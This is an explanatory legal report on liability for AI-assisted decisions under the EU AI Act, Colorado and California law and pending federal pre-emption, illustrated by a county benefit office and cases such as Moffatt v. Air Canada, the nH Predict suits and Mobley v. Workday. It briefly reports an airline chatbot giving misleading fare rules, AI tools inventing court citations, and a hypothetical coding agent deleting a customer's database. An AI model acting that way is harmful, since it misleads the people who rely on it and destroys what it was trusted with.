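Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the September decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

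Agencies that had no part in the dispute also lost access to the model. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An institution with a good exit clause and a tested substitute would have done this work in advance. Lin later blocked the government-wide ban, but by then the agencies had already had to work without Claude.

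The benefit office could face a less public version of the same dispute. Suppose the county wanted the product to refuse applications without a caseworker's involvement, and state law allowed it. OpenAI's usage policies would still forbid it. The county could object that its elected council, not a company in San Francisco, should decide how it runs its services. A tenant might welcome the restriction, but she probably couldn't enforce it because she isn't a party to the contract. OpenAI could enforce it, but would first have to find out that nobody was reading the files.

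## Finding the duties that law places on each party

A tenant can't enforce the contract between the county and its vendor, but a statute can give her rights against either of them, whatever they agreed. Each party's duties depend on the role the statute assigns it, so the same company can have heavy duties under one law and none under another.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

If the benefit office were in an EU country, the AI Act would treat the vendor as the provider of the benefits product, because the vendor developed it and sells it under its own name. The office would be the deployer, the Act's term for any organisation, public or private, that uses an AI system under its own authority. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act would also cover an American vendor, because it applies to providers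 that sell in the EU wherever they are based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include tools for deciding on public benefits. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. A product that only lists missing papers might qualify, but one that recommends refusals almost certainly wouldn't. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a vendor that relies on the exception has to document its reasoning before it sells the product, and national authorities can ask to see that reasoning.

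The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. Article 13 is the most useful to the office because it requires instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the input data it needs. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. The head of benefits could therefore expect some of the evidence she couldn't find in a system card. But for benefits tools, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the product before it goes on sale.

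Article 26 sets out what the deployer owes.

| Duty in Article 26 | What it would mean in the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | If the instructions tell reviewers to open the original documents, caseworkers must have time to open them |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | A caseworker must be able to overrule the product, in practice as well as on paper |
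| Make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls it | The office answers for the bank statements it scans, but probably not for rent tables that only the vendor can load |
| Monitor the system, warn the provider and the authorities about risks, and suspend use if necessary | The head of benefits can't wait for the vendor to confirm a fault before she stops the product |
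| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Six months may be too short if tenants can still appeal after that |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | The tenant learns that the office used a model |
| For public bodies, register the use, and don't use a system that the provider should have registered but didn't | The office looks up the product in the EU database before it starts |

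Article 26 doesn't specify how long a review should take. An office that gave its caseworkers two minutes to review each refusal would struggle to argue that they had the necessary support, but a regulator would have to establish case by case that they lacked it.

The general duty to train staff in AI is weaker. Since July 2026, providers and deployers only have to take measures to support AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. The European Commission had proposed dropping the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a version of it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). As Lewis Silkin points out, the stricter competence requirement in Article 26 still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

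A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, though each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. None of that money goes to the tenant, and the Act leaves compensation to other laws. She can complain to the authority, and if the refusal seriously affects her, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

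### The fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess a listed high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price their life or health insurance must do the same. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

The assessment describes how the office will use the system in its work, for how long and how often, and which groups it is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The county's decision record in the earlier example already covers the purpose, the objections about self-employed tenants and the named owner. The office would have to add the complaints procedure and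 explain how a wrongful refusal could affect families with children or disabled tenants.

The office notifies the national authority of the results but doesn't need its approval. It can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let the office refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. They also require the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. These changes will save small offices a good deal of work, but they also make it easier to file a generic assessment.

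The amendments make one kind of local test easier, because a deployer may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in a high-risk system. It may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. But the provision creates no duty to look for bias, so an office that never compares refusal rates by ethnic origin doesn't violate it.

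### When an institution becomes a provider

An institution can also take on the provider's duties, sometimes without noticing. Article 25 names three ways in which this happens.

The first is branding. If the office puts its own name on the vendor's high-risk product, the Act treats the office as the provider, although the office and the vendor can still divide the work by contract. The second is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Reconfiguring the product to refuse applications without a caseworker's involvement would probably qualify.

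The third is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. An institution becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose the office buys a general chatbot to draft letters, and a manager then tells caseworkers to paste in applications and ask who qualifies. The office has turned a writing assistant into a tool for deciding on benefits, so it would take on every duty the vendor would have had, including risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment, which few benefit offices could produce.

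Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's original provider must give a new provider of this kind documentation, an explanation of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. OpenAI's usage policy may not be clear enough to qualify for this exemption, because it seems to allow high-stakes decisions as long as a person reviews them. A developer could exempt itself by adding one sentence to its terms, and the office would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

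The vendor is in a better position because Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. A company that publishes free and open-source tools is exempt, unless what it publishes is a general-purpose model. The developer's standard terms would therefore need an addition before a vendor could lawfully sell a benefits product in the EU. It is hard to predict how much help a small vendor would get from a large developer, because the Act leaves the details of the agreement to the parties.

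### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to its recitals, the duties were postponed because technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess the systems were late, and because compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Commission wanted to start the duties only once it had confirmed that standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates.

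| System | Date for the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | After a significant change to their design, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

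The 2030 deadline, which the law firm Orrick mentions in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), matters most to the benefit office. If the vendor starts selling its product in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, the office could use it for more than two and a half years without the duties in Articles 26 and 27. A similar product that first went on sale in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Cuatrecasas adds that one lawful sale before the duties start applying to new products is enough to protect later copies of the same type and model.

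In practice, the exemption may not last that long. Developers retire language models after a year or two, and a vendor that replaces the model in its product arguably makes a significant change to the product's design. A vendor could therefore lose the exemption because its supplier retired a model. Until a regulator or court settles the question, an office that wants to rely on the later date should ask the vendor which changes it thinks would end the exemption.

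### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm. Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm from products. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

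Only a natural person can claim, although an insurer or heir may take over the claim. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured patient's claim, even though the Act itself doesn't provide compensation.

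An injured person can claim against the product's manufacturer and, if a component caused the defect, also against the component's manufacturer. So a model's developer could be liable alongside the vendor. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. An institution that only uses the product isn't liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies it can be.

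People who qualify under these rules are well protected. Each liable company owes the injured person the full amount, and a contract can't limit this. If a developer's contract caps its liability at 12 months' fees, the cap binds its customer but not an injured patient. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defect made a hospital's software miss a patient's sepsis and a tired doctor missed it too, the manufacturer would still owe the patient the full amount.

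Most refused tenants don't qualify because the directive covers only certain kinds of loss: death and personal injury (including medically recognised damage to mental health), damage to property (except the product itself and property used only for work), and the loss or corruption of private data. It also covers financial losses that result from these harms, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. If the 840 wrongful refusals happened in the EU, each tenant would have lost money because of software, but none could claim under the directive for that alone.

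A tenant who developed diagnosed depression after being evicted might get further, because the directive covers that kind of damage. She would still have to show that people are entitled to expect a benefits product to keep them safe from this, and that the defect caused her illness even though the caseworker and the landlord each made their own decision. The same limits would exclude most people whom a bank or employer wrongly turned down. The directive is much better suited to harm in a hospital than to harm from an office's decisions about money.

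In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such cases. It covered claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination and purely financial losses where national law compensates them. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A refused tenant can still appeal under national benefits law, and may be able to sue the authority, but she has to prove her case without this presumption.

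### Colorado's new law and the benefit office

If the county were in Colorado, its main AI law would be *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and government services and benefits. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending. A caseworker's signature therefore doesn't take the benefits product outside the act, though it might if the act applied only when AI was the principal basis for a decision.

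Tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review are exempt, as are activities relating to fraud prevention. A tenant has a right to notice and review if the county's product recommends refusing her application. Because of the fraud exemption, she might have neither if the county's fraud team used the same product to flag her as a suspect, although the flag could do more damage.

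It's also unclear whether the act covers the county itself. The act lists decisions about public benefits, but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". A company that ran the benefits programme for the county would clearly fit. The county could argue that it governs rather than does business, and the definitions don't settle the question. But this argument could hurt the county, because the act requires developers to give documents only to deployers. The head of benefits would be wise to act as if the law applied.

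The vendor is a developer under the act because it sells the product. The company that trained the model, as a component maker, is also a developer if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted for the model to be part of such a system, but not if someone built the model in without the company's actual knowledge. A company that sells general access to a model may therefore owe the county nothing under the act. The draft rules extend obligations to "midstream" developers, who come between the model's maker and the vendor, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

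Unlike EU law, Colorado's act doesn't generally treat an institution as a developer just because it adapts a tool. A county that built a benefits assistant on a general chatbot for its own use would have only a deployer's duties, because the act exempts systems that their makers use internally and don't offer to anyone else. This spares small offices duties they could hardly meet, but nobody may then have to write down the system's limitations.

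### Documents, notices and a second look

The vendor must tell the county about the product's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data as far as the vendor knows them, and how to monitor the product and review its output. It must also give notice of material updates "within a reasonable time". The act doesn't require the vendor to give notice before an update goes live or to share error rates or test results, so the county still needs contract clauses for these.

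The county must first give notice that it uses the technology, which it can do by posting the notice prominently on its website or in its office. When a decision goes against a tenant, the county has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the product's part in it, with instructions for finding out more and an explanation of her rights. She can ask for the product's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied them. She can also have factual errors in her data corrected, but not scores or predictions. The county must keep records for three years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

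She can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, know the system's limitations and main factors, and "not default to the system output". Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would fail every part of this definition that concerns the evidence. But the review happens only after a refusal, only if the tenant asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The county can still spend just two minutes on the original decision without breaching the act.

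The county would send about 14,340 of these letters a year. If one tenant in ten asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, caseworkers would spend about 360 hours a year on reviews, which would cost about $18,000 at $50 an hour. As with appeals, most wrongly refused tenants would probably never ask for a review.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation (Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). If a court counted every missing letter as a separate violation, a year without letters could in theory cost the county $287 million. An organisation usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The 60-day rule expires in 2030. The Colorado General Assembly gave the law department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would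 need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The rules were still in draft in late 2026. The attorney general published them on 11 August and took comments until a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The final rules are due before the act takes effect. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this statement doesn't bind anyone later, and wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Its complaint about timing is fair, because there may be only a few weeks between the two, which is hardly enough time for an office to redesign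 its refusal letters.

Hospitals and insurers follow partly different rules. Most health care organisations covered by federal privacy law are exempt from the notice and review duties, except when they make decisions about employment. They have separate disclosure duties when they decide on financial assistance for patients. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms count as complying with the new act.

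### Who pays for discrimination in Colorado

The act divides liability only for unlawful discrimination. If the technology materially influenced a decision that breaches the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault.

Suppose the product recommends refusing tenants of one ethnic origin more often than others, and a court awards those tenants $1 million. The court finds the vendor 60% at fault because it knew about the pattern and did not disclose it, and the county 40% at fault because it never compared refusal rates. The vendor then owes $600,000 and the county $400,000. Without this division, the tenants might have recovered the full amount from the county. Under the contract described earlier, the county could have reclaimed at most $400,000 from the vendor, leaving the county to pay at least $600,000.

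But the tenants may do worse, because the act creates no joint liability beyond what existing law permits. If the vendor went bankrupt, they could lose its $600,000 share. In the EU, an injured person who qualifies under the Product Liability Directive can collect everything from any liable company that still has money.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these meets the condition, so a vendor that advertises a product as a way to process refusals faster can't rely on a line in the manual that forbids that use. But if the county used a letter-drafting tool to choose which tenants to refuse, the tool's developer would normally be protected and the county alone would be liable. This gives developers a reason to describe their products' uses narrowly and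 institutions a reason to keep the sales materials.

The act also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. The vendor can't make the county cover the $600,000, and the county can't pass on its $400,000. But a developer that met its documentation duties can still enforce such a term if the customer used the system in a way the developer never intended or offered. Other terms remain valid, including the usual caps on liability for losses unrelated to discrimination, and either party can buy insurance.

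Neither using the technology nor complying with the act is a defence to any obligation under state or federal law. The county can't answer a discrimination claim by showing that it sent all 14,340 letters on time. But the act gives tenants no new right to sue. Tenants who lost money because of an outdated rent limit or a missing bank statement would have to rely on benefits law or other existing claims, and the rules on shared fault and indemnities wouldn't apply to them.

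### What Colorado repealed

The new act replaced one from 2024 that never took effect. The older act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes, for developers and deployers | No, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
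| Annual impact assessment by the deployer | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Notice and explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable, with a definition of what counts |
| Division of fault and ban on indemnities | No | Yes, for discrimination |

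The 2024 act already provided a right to human review on appeal, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the right as new. The new act adds a definition that makes it harder to pass off a quick signature as a review.

Critics of the 2024 act thought its requirements were unworkable and especially hard on small companies. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

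EPIC is right about the loss of the impact assessment, which would have obliged the county to look for problems before anyone was refused. The new act mostly requires telling people afterwards. Still, if a court later divides the fault for discrimination, a county that skipped the tests will have trouble showing that the vendor was mainly to blame.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the developer, the vendor and the institution. For example, if a coding agent deleted a customer's database, the company behind it couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

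AB 316 doesn't create liability. The plaintiff still needs a legal claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was at fault. If a refused tenant sued a California county over the outdated rent limits, the county could blame the vendor for failing to load the current ones, but it couldn't blame the product for deciding to use the old ones. This rule suits the problem of many hands fairly well, because defendants have to talk about what people did.

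California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, but they would not help this tenant. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that they apply only to businesses above certain sizes and don't cover public benefits. They also apply only where technology substantially replaces a human decision. A human reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A large employer would therefore be covered if its managers signed every AI-generated rejection unread, but not if they reviewed each one in this way.

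### Could federal law override the states?

An American county that plans around these state laws has to consider whether they will survive. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding them, but the administration had taken steps against them. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

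EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state law. This generally seems correct, because pre-emption has to rest on the Constitution, a federal statute or a rule that Congress authorised an agency to make. But a lawsuit or the loss of federal money can still lead a state to change its law, and Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled.

The bills in Congress differ in how much state law they would displace. A bipartisan House draft from June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September included a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

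The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, state procurement rules, and rules for deployers and users. In November, Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it protects people more than the federal law does. Democrats will control the House from January 2027.

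The state laws on frontier developers are the most obvious targets of such a bill. Colorado's requirements for notices and human review would probably survive because they bind deployers. The vendor's duty to document its product's limitations is less secure, because Colorado classifies the vendor as a developer and a court might treat the documents as a form of risk transparency. If that duty no longer applied, a state or county could still require the same documents as a condition of buying the product, because the bill preserves procurement rules.

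## Who has answered in court and before public inquiries

Most of these statutes are too new to have produced judgments. Courts and inquiries have so far mostly judged automated decisions under older law on negligence, contracts, discrimination and social security.

Few of the court cases are over. When an American judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only that they could amount to a breach of the law. A settlement ends a case without any finding, and the defendant usually admits no wrongdoing.

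### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known case against an institution is small, but it reached a final decision. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

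An Air Canada representative admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words". But the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

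The tribunal summarized Air Canada's argument as amounting to a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. That claim is often attributed to the airline itself, for example in *AI and Liability* by the security researcher Schneier (2026). The ruling is well known, but it is a limited precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts, and because the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced. An institution with a clear contract and a competent lawyer might do better.

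Nobody litigated how an airline and its supplier should divide such a loss. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. The decision doesn't name the developer or state how many other grieving customers got the same answer.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, involves much greater harm but is years from a verdict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth supplied nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs are customers of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and the estates of customers who have died. These plans are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people.

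The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the model determine coverage in place of physicians and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. Some patients paid up to $70,000 for further care themselves, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Others went without care, and the plaintiffs attribute worsening injuries and deaths to the denials. They also allege that patients who appealed denials won over 90% of the time. Even if that figure is right, it covers only people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

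UnitedHealth denies all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Its position on the nH Predict model is less clear. The court recorded in 2025 that the company denied any use of it. But according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, part of the same group, described it as a guide for informing families and caregivers about the help a patient may need. The two statements are compatible if the company meant only that it didn't use the model to decide coverage.

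The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before they can sue. Judge John Tunheim waived this requirement because, if the allegations were true, hardly anyone could meet it. The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, ending those cases before a court could review them.

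Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract, which promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that the model was inaccurate, if they show that it made the decisions instead of the staff. Any institution that tells people a professional decided their case could face similar claims. An insurer could weaken such claims by disclosing the model in its contracts, even if its decisions didn't improve.

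According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the plaintiffs' loss is the extra premium customers paid for a service they didn't get. Under this measure too, oddly, a customer who was never denied care could recover money, while the premium would bear no relation to the injuries of someone who was. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The court let it add this defence on 1 September 2026, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

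The judge has not yet certified a class, so the case still formally concerns only the named plaintiffs. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a timetable that would have the case ready for trial in December 2027, but the court asked both sides in its September order to propose later deadlines. The plaintiffs did, however, gain broad access to documents on the insurer's AI-driven claims process through an order of 9 March 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

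A case against the insurer Humana has gone much the same way. Humana argued that federal law overrode the plaintiffs' claims and that it was the wrong defendant, according to the *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025). Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports that the judge let some of the plaintiffs' claims proceed because they concern whether the contract allows AI to be used in reviewing insurance claims. No court has ordered either insurer to pay anything.

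### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have been much quicker to hold lawyers to account for filing precedents that an AI tool invented. In an early example, *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, ChatGPT had made up ten cases, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, was not a party to the case.

By December 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had counted about 712 decisions worldwide about AI-invented content in court cases, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Fines evidently haven't stopped people from submitting invented content, though part of the increase may come from more people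 using AI and more judges checking.

An Oregon family's dispute over a winery produced one of the largest penalties. Over five months, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. When this came to light, they gave no explanation and offered to correct the briefs only if the other side sought sanctions, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). One of the clients may have helped produce the false citations with an AI tool, but the lawyers still had to answer for them. The judge imposed $110,000 in fines and legal fees on two lawyers and criticised them and their clients for a lack of candour, the ABA Journal reports.

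Reports of sanction amounts sometimes differ. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the sanctions on two lawyers at over $100,000, whereas ComplexDiscovery reports a $30,000 fine. The higher figure may include the other side's legal costs.

Buying a reputable product doesn't protect a lawyer either. Mealey's' *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 in January 2026 over eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The duty to the court was the lawyer's own, though the lawyer could perhaps try to recover the money from the supplier.

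These cases are easy to decide because anyone can look up whether a precedent exists, often within minutes, and lawyers had a duty to check long before AI. A case involving a benefits caseworker who had two minutes and an incomplete file would be harder to decide.

### Workday and the employers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is an important test of whether a supplier can be held responsible for its customers' decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person had read the application.

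Mobley sued Workday in 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. He alleged that Workday's tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that federal employment discrimination laws don't cover it.

Rita Lin (2024), who later also ruled in Anthropic's case against the Defense Department, largely disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She noted that these laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, so a company that takes over a function employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable as their agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of "disparate impact" proceed. Those claims concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

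| Date | What the court decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A software supplier can be an employer's agent | Whether Workday was one in fact |
| May 2025 | People over forty can join the age claim together, for now | Whether their cases are similar enough to stay together |
| March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reports | Whether an appeals court will agree |
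| May 2026 | Workday can keep its bias tests confidential | How the plaintiffs will prove their case without them |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law can proceed | Whether Workday broke that law |

None of these rulings finds that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In July 2026, the lawyer Fellows called the case "far from a final merits decision" (*The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). That month Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

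The May 2025 ruling made the case famous because of its possible size. Law and the Workplace, a law-firm blog, quotes Workday as stating that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its tools in the relevant period. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the same 1.1 billion as applications processed, which would include successful ones. Under either description, the number of applicants would be smaller if some people applied more than once.

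The June 2026 ruling matters most to suppliers. Workday argued that under California law its liability depended on that of its customers. Lin held instead that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, applicants in other states may also be able to rely on California law. Lin rejected some additions to the complaint, including a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to make them.

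The dispute over evidence shows how hard it can be to prove such a case. Workday has tested its tools for bias and mentions this in a published fact sheet, but it doesn't have to hand over the test data because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday had no right to demand those records from its customers, while some of the customers told the plaintiffs to get them from Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The county could face the same difficulty if it waited for a lawsuit before asking its vendor for test results.

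### Should a supplier count as an agent?

Lin's main argument is that if a supplier can't be held liable as an agent, no one might be liable for discrimination caused by its tool. At a hearing, she asked Workday to imagine a supplier that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination.

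The argument is persuasive about secret, deliberate discrimination but weaker for the claims that remain in the case, which allege disparate impact and so don't require intent. Mobley could in principle bring such claims against the employers even if they had no idea how the software worked. In practice, he would have to sue a hundred companies separately, and each would have only a small part of the data. That is a good reason to want the supplier in court, but it doesn't show that the law already makes the supplier an agent.

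Workday objected that "agent" in these statutes only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and that a federal appeals court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin replied that Workday had raised these points too late and that they were wrong anyway. Lin reasoned that the appeals court had wanted to protect individual employees with limited resources, which doesn't apply to a large company whose customers don't tightly control it. Workday also argued that it was up to Congress to close any gap, but Lin thought Congress had already done so by writing "any agent" into the law.

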